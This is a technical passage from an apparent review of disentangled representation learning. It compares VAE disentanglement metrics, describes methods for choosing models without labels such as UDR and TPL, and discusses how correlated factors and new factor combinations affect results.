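A modularity of 0.85 in one paper and 0.64 in another may therefore describe the same code.

The next table summarises what each score mainly rewards and which settings affect it.

| Score | Mainly rewards | Settings that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | modularity, loosely | number of pairs, classifier training |
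| FactorVAE | modularity | number of images per vote, rule for inactive latents |
| MIG | compactness | bins or other estimator, means or samples |
| Modularity score | modularity | the same as for MIG |
| SAP | compactness and linear prediction | type of predictor |
| DCI | all three, separately | type of predictor, measure of importance |
| InfoMEC | all three, separately | information estimator, rule for inactive latents |

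### Settings that change the result

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use the means of a VAE's posterior, whereas Chen and colleagues compute MIG from the full posterior. Suppose a latent's mean is 1 for large shapes and −1 for small ones, and both sizes are equally common. The mean then carries the full bit of information about size. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 1, a sample from it carries only about 0.49 bits. If no other latent carried information about size, binning the means instead of sampling would roughly double this factor's contribution to MIG.

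The measured information also depends on how the values are binned. When a latent's values crowd together, bins of equal width put most images into a few bins, which lowers the measured information. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid this because they depend only on the order of the values, which stretching the axis does not change. *GDLAM* (2026), which scores codes for robot actions against seven factors, uses 20 such bins per continuous variable. With few images, binning also makes unrelated variables appear to share information. For unrelated variables with $a$ and $b$ bins, the estimate from $N$ images averages about $(a-1)(b-1)/2N$ nats, which is 0.09 nats when $a=10$, $b=20$ and $N=1{,}000$.

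Hsu and colleagues avoid binning continuous latents by estimating information from the distances between neighbouring data points. They found that their estimates barely depend on the number of neighbours, whereas binned estimates depend heavily on the bins. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) compares a nearest-neighbour estimator with a neural one. The two estimators give different values but rank methods consistently, so comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons between papers. The 2025 paper also uses the name MIG for a different quantity, the gap between two blocks of latents in their information about a label.

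The BetaVAE score is especially sensitive to its settings. Kim and Mnih found that it kept rising as they trained the classifier for longer. One evaluation also took about 30 minutes on a GPU, compared with a few seconds for their own score. Chen and colleagues evaluated 20 trained VAEs with different numbers of pairs $L$, and found that a larger $L$ raised the scores, narrowed the differences between models and changed how the models ranked.

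### Testing the scores on constructed codes

Trained networks are poor for testing a disentanglement score, because nobody knows exactly how their latents relate to the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore computed codes directly from random factor values. In one experiment, they encoded each factor more than once and used eight latents in every code. The DCI scores in the table use random forests.

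| Score | Sine and cosine of each angle | Two copies of each factor | Four copies of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI informativeness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three codes are modular, and only DCI completeness distinguishes two copies from four. The sine and cosine code scores 0.6 on SAP because a linear regression on the sine explains $6/\pi^2\approx0.61$ of the variance in an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, while one on the cosine explains none. This reason is unrelated to the code's quality.

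Another experiment gradually mixed each factor into a second latent. The BetaVAE score remained perfect even when every latent was an equal blend of two factors, because each factor still had its own pair of latents with small differences. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports that MIG and SAP fall to 0 under partial mixing, so they cannot distinguish moderate from complete entanglement. DCI reaches 0 only when every latent matters equally for every factor.

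*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) applies several scores to a rotated code and a random one. The rotated code got 0.96 on the BetaVAE score, 0.34 on FactorVAE, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement, while the random code got 0.34, 0.33, 0 and 0 respectively. A BetaVAE score close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the latents align with the factors, and a FactorVAE score can be about the same for a rotated code as for a random one.

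The same problem occurs in trained models. Chen and colleagues compared the BetaVAE score with MIG on 200 β-VAEs. The model on which the two metrics disagreed most ranked above 75% of the others on the BetaVAE score but above only 26% on MIG. Only scale looked disentangled in this model. Its position latents were not aligned with the factors, and two latents rotated the shape in opposite directions.

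MIG can also be too strict. A square in dSprites looks the same after a quarter turn, so an encoder cannot recover its recorded angle from the image, and even the best possible code scores below the maximum for rotation. Noise also lowers MIG, although it doesn't necessarily make a code less modular or compact.

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with random forests is the best all-round choice. It handles nonlinear relationships and both continuous and categorical factors, but it is slow and needs careful tuning. The faster linear version, which uses a lasso (a regression that pushes small weights to zero), scored pure noise above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. It also rated codes with duplicate latents as perfectly compact, because the lasso keeps one copy and discards the rest. The choice of score can change which model a researcher picks. When Carbonneau and colleagues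 trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on Cars3D and SmallNORB, the ranking of the models often depended on the score.

They also argue that a good metric should score a code well if its factors are cleanly separated along rotated axes. Saha and colleagues account for rotation by using labels to find the directions before computing MIG.

### Correlated factors, extra latents and small samples

Research on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning mostly uses other scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI. MCC is the average absolute correlation between factors and latents under the one-to-one pairing that maximizes it. $R^2$ is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains. It measures explicitness and cannot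 detect a rotation of the code.

Joshi and colleagues also tested these scores on constructed codes and found that each one fails in at least one common situation. When the factors are correlated, MCC can give an entangled code a high score. For example, if two factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1 and the latents are $2s_1+s_2$ and $s_1+2s_2$, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the encoder is the same. In their experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem and fell almost to zero, even though the codes still contained all the information about the factors.

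Extra latents can also inflate the DCI disentanglement score. For a code in which every latent was a linear mixture of factors, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which usually have far more latents than labelled factors.

Small samples can make noise look disentangled. A random code scored 0.83 on MCC when it had as many latents as factors and half as many latents as samples. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A code with 64 latents evaluated on 500 labelled images exceeds that ratio.

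A code that leaves out factors can also score well. MCC stayed at 1.0 when the code kept only one of ten factors, because it counts only matched pairs. For DCI disentanglement, Joshi and colleagues report both a perfect score and a steady decline. The score depends on how the predictor measures importance. A lasso that cannot predict a factor gives the latents almost no weight, so the missing factor hardly counts. Tree-based methods often scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, so a missing factor counts as much as any other.

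A code can leave out a factor without losing information if the factors it includes determine the missing one. For example, voltage in a circuit equals current times resistance, so a code with current and resistance need not include voltage. None of the tested scores accounted for this kind of redundancy. The study did not cover discrete factors or noisy encoders, so its results apply only partly to VAEs trained on dSprites.

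### What to report

Because no single score captures all three properties, a paper should report modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, for example with DCI or InfoMEC. Adding MIG or the FactorVAE score makes it easier to compare results with older work. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each factor separately, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every factor is fairly well separated or that one is missing. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, averages all applicable scores with equal weight. The average is convenient for ranking but hides such differences. The benchmark also lists results for each score.

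Papers should report reconstruction error alongside these scores, because a model can become more modular by dropping a factor that is hard to encode. They should also state the estimator, number of bins, predictor and number of images, and whether the scores use means or samples.

Evaluating one model several times shows how much its score varies with the random choice of images or the fitting of the predictor, while training with several seeds shows how reliably the method works. Saha and colleagues, for instance, used ten seeds per method and reported the reconstruction error. Lang and colleagues warn that results from a single run are hard to reproduce. Reported results should include every completed run, even poor ones like those the original β-VAE experiments left out.

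Every score needs a baseline. In those experiments, even an untrained VAE scored well above chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend also scoring a random code with the same number of latents and samples, to show how much of a result could come from chance.

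## Choosing a model when the factors are not labelled

All the scores above compare a model's latents with recorded factor values. Someone with a folder of unlabelled photographs has no such values, which is usually why they chose an unsupervised method. If they train fifty models, they cannot use MIG to pick the best one, and this matters because the models vary in quality.

### The 12,000-model experiment

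To find out how much the models differ, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which is Burgess and colleagues' β-VAE with a rising capacity. They gave each method six regularisation strengths and ran every combination with 50 random seeds, which set the networks' initial weights among other things. They repeated this on seven data sets, training 12,600 models in all. The data sets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and three versions of dSprites, one with coloured shapes, one with noisy backgrounds and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. All the models had the same network architecture, optimiser, batch size and number of latents (ten).

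The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On Cars3D, a model with a good seed and a poor regularization strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength. A regression on the objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over scores and data sets. Adding the strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that strength and seed matter more than the objective. Together they do, but strength added only 22 points, less than the objective explained. The strengths were also fixed in advance, so a method might have done better with values outside its range.

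Most of the scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but less so on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were closely related, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement. The modularity score agreed poorly with the rest. In the longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues show two Shapes3D models whose traversals look about equally disentangled. One has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI score (0.77 against 0.94).

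### Selection without labels, and settings from other data

The reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the ELBO and the total correlation can all be computed without labels. Each correlated with disentanglement in some cases, but the pattern varied with the data set and the score used to measure disentanglement. This is unsurprising, since the impossibility theorem shows that an entangled model can fit the images as well as a disentangled one.

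Another option is to tune a method on a labelled set such as dSprites and reuse the best settings elsewhere. To test this, the experimenters picked the setting that scored highest with one seed, then compared it under a new seed with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well. Guessing would give about 50%. The longer study added MPI3D, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models.

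| Where the chosen setting was tested | Original study | Longer study |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Only the last two rows apply when the user's own data have no labels, and in both the advantage over guessing is small. Settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between the other datasets. Transfer also does not show which seed to use, which matters because a good setting still produces some bad runs.

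Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is an imperfect measure because a code that allows only poor predictions can still score close to 1, as some AnnealedVAEs did on the *Scream* images. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models disentangled well, that models trained with labels might behave differently, and that they did not test other benefits such as fairness or interpretability.

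Researchers still often avoid the selection problem by using the true factors. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls unsupervised selection "a significant open problem" and tunes its β-VAE and FactorVAE baselines by MIG, a practice it calls "oracle validation". Such tuning allows a fair comparison of what the methods can achieve, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model for unlabelled data.

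### Ranking models by agreement between seeds

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, start from the idea that disentangled models resemble one another, while each entangled model is entangled in its own way. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train several seeds for each setting.
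2. Pair each model with $P$ others that have the same setting and different seeds.
3. Encode the same images with both models of a pair, and score how closely their latents match one to one.
4. Give each model the median of its $P$ scores.

For step 3, let $R_{ab}$ be the absolute correlation between latent $a$ of one model and latent $b$ of the other. Taking the absolute value allows for a reversed axis. If the models have $d_1$ and $d_2$ informative latents, meaning latents whose KL divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01 nats, the score is

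$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b\frac{(\max_aR_{ab})^2}{\sum_aR_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{(\max_bR_{ab})^2}{\sum_bR_{ab}}\right],$$

where the outer sums cover only informative latents. In practice, Duan and colleagues preferred a version that replaces correlations with the weights of a lasso regression.

Suppose two models each have two latents. If each latent in the first model has a correlation of 1 with one latent in the second and 0 with the other, the score is 1. If the second model's axes are then rotated by 45 degrees, all four correlations are 0.71 in absolute value and the score falls to 0.35.

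Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 models, training six VAE methods with six settings and 50 seeds each on dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. On the first two datasets, they compared UDR with four supervised scores using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when each model could also be paired with models from other settings. This was nearly as high as the average correlation among the supervised scores themselves, 0.67. UDR also did reasonably well with few comparisons. For β-VAEs on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model, 0.60 with 20 and 0.61 with 45.

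UDR has another advantage over supervised scores, because a data set may have several sensible sets of factors. For example, a model might describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Either model can score well on UDR if the runs agree, while a supervised score favours the one that matches the labels. A model that uses red, green and blue would still not suit someone who needs a hue slider.

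The method remains in use. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses UDR to choose hyperparameters for a model designed to identify concepts in a language model's activations.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of the true factors

UDR tests only statistical identifiability, so if both models in the example above used the same diagonal axes, they would again score 1. Duan and colleagues justify UDR with Rolínek's theory of why VAEs tend to learn certain axes, and high agreement may mean only that the runs learned those axes.

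Those axes can differ from the true factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argue that VAEs succeed on the usual test sets because the true factors happen to lie along the directions of greatest local variance. They slightly altered every image in dSprites and Shapes3D to add variance along other directions without changing the factors. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE methods dropped drastically, but a non-variational method that learns from the order of images in time was unaffected. If several VAEs learn the same new directions, they will agree with one another but still miss the factors.

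Agreement also favours factors that change many pixels. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) used UDR to adjust hyperparameters during training, and very consistently separated the factors with the highest variance in the images. Models could all get high UDR scores while ignoring a small detail that the user cares about, such as the direction of someone's gaze. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn all of them, and suggest comparing models with the same number of informative latents.

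UDR also cannot find a single good model among many bad ones. If only one run in five succeeds, a successful model is mostly compared with failures, and its few good matches have little effect on the median. UDR also assumes that factors are continuous and that latents change monotonically with them, which does not suit a factor such as shape.

For GANs, Lin and colleagues found that UDR performed poorly and proposed ModelCentrality. It treats the codes behind one model's generated images as if they were the true factors, and computes the FactorVAE score of another model's encoder against them. It then selects the model closest to all the others. On their benchmarks, the selected model outperformed models chosen with supervised tuning. The same objection applies, though, since the most central model is wrong if most runs share an error.

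### Perceptual simplicity

Zhu and colleagues proposed a score in 2021 that needs only one model. They assume that moving along a disentangled axis changes an image in a simple way, and so covers less perceptual distance than moving along a mixed one. They measure this distance with VGG16, an image classification network. In their Shapes3D example, rotating the axes mixes wall colour and floor colour. They added up the distances along a traversal at each angle, and the total reached a local minimum whenever the rotated axes lined up with the original ones.

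Traversal Perceptual Length (TPL) is computed by moving each latent from −4 to 4 in about 50 steps, adding up the distances between successive images, and averaging this total over starting points. The score is the sum of the averaged totals that exceed a threshold, and lower scores are better.

Whether the score can detect a rotation depends on how the distance combines changes in two image features. Suppose a unit step along either of two factors changes a different feature by 1. A unit step along the diagonal then changes both features by 0.71. If the distance adds these changes, the diagonal step has length 1.41, so the original axes score better. If the distance is Euclidean, a unit step has length 1 in every direction, so the score is the same for the original and rotated axes. In the experiments, the original axes were local minima of the score for most pairs of factors, with exceptions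 such as shape and size.

Zhu and colleagues computed TPL for 1,800 dSprites models from the 12,000-model experiment. The table shows TPL's rank correlations with four supervised scores, and compares TPL with UDR on β-TCVAE models.

| Ranking method and models | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL, all models | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| TPL, models with more than four active latents | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
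| TPL, β-TCVAE models | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| UDR, β-TCVAE models | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Without a filter, TPL gave its best ranks to roughly 250 models that encoded only three of the five factors, because fewer active latents make a smaller sum. Requiring more than four active latents removed these models. That threshold made sense for dSprites, which has five factors, but a user with unfamiliar data may not know how many factors there are. TPL also favours generators that produce blurry images, so Zhu and colleagues recommend checking image quality separately.

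In another test, they trained 30 seeds of their own GAN and kept the ten with the best TPL. The average FactorVAE score (out of 100) of these ten was only slightly higher than that of ten unselected seeds, at 84.2 versus 83.5 on dSprites and 93.4 versus 92.0 on Shapes3D. The standard deviation differed more, falling from 6.9 to 4.2 on dSprites and from 6.5 to 3.3 on Shapes3D, so selection seems mainly to have removed bad runs.

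### A small set of labels

Labelling a hundred images may be practical even when labelling a full data set is not. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained models without labels, computed MIG, DCI disentanglement or SAP on 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and kept the model with the highest score. They then tested that model on 10,000 other images. They chose each model from a set of 36, trained with six regularisation strengths and six random seeds. The full study covered 23,040 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

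With 100 labels, MIG and DCI ranked the models much as most of the full test scores did. SAP did worse because it trains a separate classifier on each latent, and 100 images cannot cover the 183 car types in Cars3D. Imperfect labels also worked. Reducing each factor to at most five values did little harm and helped SAP, and replacing 10% of the values with random ones made little difference. Labelling just two factors weakened the rankings more, though they remained useful. The authors therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely over labelling fewer factors precisely.

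Labels can do more if they also enter the training. In a second trial with 28,800 models, Locatello and colleagues used 90% of the labelled images for training and the rest for selection. They scaled each factor $s_i$ to between 0 and 1, assigned it to latent mean $\mu_i$, and added this loss with its own weight:

$$-\sum_i\big[s_i\log\sigma(\mu_i)+(1-s_i)\log(1-\sigma(\mu_i))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With 100 exact labels, models trained this way won 70.5% of the comparisons with models that used labels only for selection. They won 64.8% with coarse labels and 67.5% with noisy ones. With only two labelled factors, the two approaches tied. Training an encoder on the labels alone gave worse results, so the unlabelled images still helped.

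Using labels is the strongest of the three responses because they directly identify the factors the user wants. But the evidence comes from artificial datasets in which every combination of factors occurs. In their longer study, Locatello and colleagues also found that scores from 100 images varied much more between repeated evaluations than scores from 10,000.

### A procedure for unlabelled data

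The following procedure combines these results. Its recommended numbers are starting points, since no experiment has established the best values for an unfamiliar data set.

1. **Write down the wanted factors and the selection rule before training.** Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the model learned was the goal.
2. **Train at least six seeds for each of about six strengths.** This matches the 36 models in the few-label trial and gives UDR five comparisons per model. If one run in five is good, six seeds have a 74% chance of including a good one, and 20 seeds have a 99% chance. The 12,600 models took about 2.5 years on one P100 GPU, or 1.75 hours each, so 36 similar models would take about 63 hours.
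3. **Remove clear failures.** Discard models that lose visible content in their reconstructions or have fewer active latents than there are wanted factors. Reconstruction error is useful here as a filter but not as a ranking.
4. **Make a shortlist with UDR or TPL.** Compare models with similar numbers of active latents, and add a few randomly chosen models to see whether the ranking helps.
5. **Inspect traversals without knowing which model made them.**
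6. **Label about 100 random images if people can recognise the factors.** Use them to choose from all the remaining models, since the shortlist may have excluded the best one.

A fair inspection uses the same ten or so randomly chosen starting images for every model. It shows every latent over the same range, in shuffled order and with the model names hidden. At least two people write down what changes in each row, and a latent counts as a success only if it has the same effect from most starting images. Sharp pictures and smooth movement can make an entangled model look good, so the inspection can include a copy of a model with its latent axes rotated by 45 degrees. If viewers rate the copy as highly as the original, they are judging how the pictures look rather than whether each latent controls one factor.

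Locatello and colleagues argue that choosing models by eye is a form of supervision that researchers should disclose. Choosing by eye also takes time. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* notes that matching latents to factors by hand can lower performance, and instead matches them automatically using classifiers trained on labels. Automatic matching raised one existing video model's score on one multi-factor task from 0.67 to 0.71.

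Labels are worth collecting whenever the user needs particular factors, especially ones that change few pixels. Labelling five factors in 100 images takes 500 judgements, which at ten seconds each is less than an hour and a half, far less than the training time. If the labels cover all the wanted factors, it is usually better to use most of them in training as well. If nobody can recognise the factors, as with many microscope images, agreement between seeds may be the only evidence, and the result is better described as reproducible axes than as the true factors.

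The final evaluation needs a separate set of labelled images, because choosing the model with the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates its quality. If 36 models were equally good and the score had a random error of 0.05, the selected model would appear about 0.11 better than it was. A report should give the number of models trained, the selection rule, and the number and type of labels. It should also give the median and range of scores over seeds next to the selected model's score, so readers can see how much the result depended on the selection.

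## Testing the representation on correlated factors, new combinations and real tasks

The standard test sets contain every combination of factors equally often, but in real photographs the factors are correlated. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and the training data may contain no camels on grass. A model that scores well on dSprites could still fail on such photographs. Even if it separates the factors correctly, the separate axes may not help with the user's task, because an entangled code can hold the same information.

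### Training on correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, resampled Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D so that one pair of factors was correlated. They drew the pair from

$$p(c_1,c_2)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{(c_1-\alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, object size rose with the viewing angle. They trained the same six VAE methods as the 12,000-model experiment, with 180 models for each data set and correlation strength.

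When size and angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, two latents typically each encoded a mix of both. One followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and the other followed departures from it. Higher scores in the table mean that the correlated factors were more entangled, or harder to separate using their latents.

| Correlation | Shapes3D, size and angle | dSprites, orientation and x position | MPI3D, two arm joints |
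|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Medium, σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Weak, σ = 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Typical uncorrelated pair, σ = 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. Träuble and colleagues also found that standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, can hide a single entangled pair.

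The cause lies in the independent prior. Suppose that height $c_1$ and foot length $c_2$ are normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A decoder with one latent for each would generate too many tall people with tiny feet. Its best possible log-likelihood falls short of the optimum by the total correlation of the two factors, which is 0.51 nats per image. Another pair of latents avoids this loss:

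$$z_1=\frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}},\qquad z_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}.$$

These latents are independent standard normals, so they fit the prior exactly, but each one changes both height and foot length. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are dependent and the prior is factorised, a model can match the image distribution only if its latents are entangled. Unlabelled images then give a reason to reject the aligned code, whereas the impossibility theorem shows only that they give no reason to prefer it.

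An explicit penalty on dependence also favors the entangled code. If we ignore the encoder's noise, FactorVAE's penalty with $\gamma=40$ adds about 20 to the aligned code's loss and nothing to the entangled code's. An aligned encoder could reduce the penalty by encoding one factor less precisely, but the decoder would then reconstruct the images less accurately.

### Repairs with labels or pairs

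A small number of labels can correct a trained model. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to find the two latents that carried the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the predictions. On strongly correlated Shapes3D, this reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The linear version fails when the correlation is spread over more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order, but a nonlinear network can help then.

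Training Ada-GVAE on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor also worked. When that factor was one of the two correlated factors, the experimenters drew its new value from the values that were likely given the other, so the image pairs never broke the correlation. The models still often achieved a perfect DCI score. In the example of height and foot length, two images that differ only in foot length differ in both latents of the entangled code but in only one latent of the aligned code.

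These pairs came from known factor values, and similar pairs may be impossible to collect for some real data. We can film a robot arm while only one joint moves, but we can't photograph a person at two ages with everything else unchanged.

### Requiring only that every combination can occur

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with a weaker requirement, that the latents have factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values with positive probability. It is factorised if every value of one latent can occur with every value of the others, however rarely. A camel on grass is unlikely but possible, so animal and background can satisfy this condition even though they are correlated.

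Their penalty takes a batch of codes $Z$ and considers two latents at a time. It combines every value of the first latent in the batch with every value of the second, and measures how far each combination is from the nearest code in the batch. The largest of these distances is the penalty for that pair of latents:

$$\hat d=\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{(a,b)\in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{z\in Z}\;\big\|(a,b)-(z_i,z_j)\big\|,$$

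where $Z_i$ is the set of values that latent $i$ takes in the batch. Training adds a multiple of $\hat d$ to the reconstruction loss or to the full β-VAE loss. The reconstruction term is necessary because an encoder could otherwise reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code.

Suppose the codes of a very large batch fill a square from −1 to 1 on both axes. The penalty is then close to zero, even if most of the codes lie near one diagonal. If the codes are rotated by 45 degrees, they fill a diamond, and the corners of the box around it are a distance of 1 from the nearest code. The penalty is therefore larger for the kind of rotated code that a requirement of independence can favour. But the nonlinear map in the impossibility proof sends the square onto itself, so the penalty cannot exclude that map, and Roth and colleagues still rely on the biases of the network to do so.

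They trained more than 20,000 models and measured DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test images. Each cell in the table gives the median score after training without correlations, followed by the score when one factor was correlated with all the others.

| Model | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.12 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 0.91 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
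| β-TCVAE | 0.77 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE with support penalty | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.16 |

The penalty improved every score, but strong correlations still lowered all of them. When one factor was correlated with all the others, no method had a median score above 0.25 on dSprites or MPI3D. These results also come from well-tuned settings, which a user could not easily identify without labels. On MPI3D, the best setting turned off all the usual VAE penalties and kept only the new one.

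The true factors are not always independent. For example, a square that varies in size but has to stay inside the frame cannot be large when its center is close to the edge, so requiring independence would penalize the true factors, size and position.

### Withholding combinations from training

A model with disentangled latents seems like it should be able to handle new combinations of factors. If one latent stands for shape and another for position, a model trained on squares on the left and hearts on the right should be able to draw a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) by removing images from the training set and then having the model reconstruct them.

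| Test | Images removed from dSprites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of angles | Every model succeeded |
| All images with a certain pair of values | All squares in the right half | Every model failed |
| Values outside the training range | All shapes in the right half | Every model failed |

The first test removes one of 243 combinations, so the model has seen very similar images and can interpolate between them. The second removes half of all squares. Montero and colleagues tested VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with different penalties, and found that the degree of disentanglement did not affect whether a model passed, but did affect how it failed. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen in that place, such as an ellipse instead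 of a square.

These failures might have occurred because none of the models was perfectly disentangled. To test this, the experimenters also trained a decoder on the true factor values, without an encoder. It still could not draw the missing squares, so a perfectly disentangled input was not enough for the decoder to generalise.

### Where the encoder goes wrong

The encoder can also fail. To test this, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, needed highly disentangled models, so they used a training task that revealed some information about the factors. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to draw the first image with the shape from the second. It did so by swapping parts of the two latent vectors. Because each example changed only one factor, the task encouraged the model to encode each factor in a separate latent. Typical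 models in the analysis reached alignment scores above 0.95.

The experimenters then looked at the codes for combinations that the models had never seen, such as squares on the right in dSprites and blue or purple pills in Shapes3D. The encoders placed these images in the wrong part of the latent space, where their codes overlapped with those of familiar images. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, but the codes for new combinations were more variable. The reconstructions usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape.

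An encoder can therefore get a high disentanglement score on familiar images and still fail in both ways. The score describes the encoder only on the combinations used to compute it, and training does not directly constrain what the network does on others. The identifiability theorems also hold only for the training distribution, as Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*.

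Schott and colleagues compared 17 approaches and trained more than 2,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of artificial celebrity faces. The approaches included β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, ordinary networks trained on labels, and large networks pretrained on other photographs. For the VAEs, they trained a small network to predict the factors from the latents. The test images contained new combinations of factor values, values between those in the training set, or values outside the training range.

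All the approaches did poorly when a factor was outside the range seen in training. The models tended to predict a value inside that range, so a network trained only on small and medium objects would underestimate the size of a large one. Their predictions of the other factors stayed fairly accurate as long as only one factor was out of range. Networks trained with full labels had the same problem, so it isn't specific to unsupervised disentanglement, though disentanglement didn't solve it.

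However, Träuble and colleagues' most disentangled model trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data correctly reconstructed combinations of size and viewing angle that had zero probability in training, even though its latents mixed the two factors. The codes of the new images also extended the regular grid formed by the codes of familiar ones. They examined only one model closely, so the result doesn't show how common such success is. The kind of factor may also matter. Size and viewing angle both vary smoothly, whereas the combinations that Montero's models failed on paired shape with another property, and the pixels that change when a shape moves depend on which shape it is.

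Montero and colleagues concluded in 2022 that whether a model generalises depends crucially on how factors combine in the image. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also treats interacting factors as the hard case, and calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations unclear. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) notes that the early successes of VAEs did not extend to harder tests.

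Users with labels for two factors can run a simple version of the test on their own model. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) proposes choosing one value of each factor, such as one shape and one size, and withholding the images that have both. Users then train a small network to predict the factors from the codes of the remaining images, and test whether it can recognise the new combination in the withheld images. This tests the encoder without requiring a good decoder. For a full test, the encoder must also be trained without the withheld images.

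### Does a task need separate axes?

A disentangled code may help with a task because its axes separate the factors, or because it contains more information about them. Comparing two trained models rarely shows which explanation is right, since the models differ in both respects.

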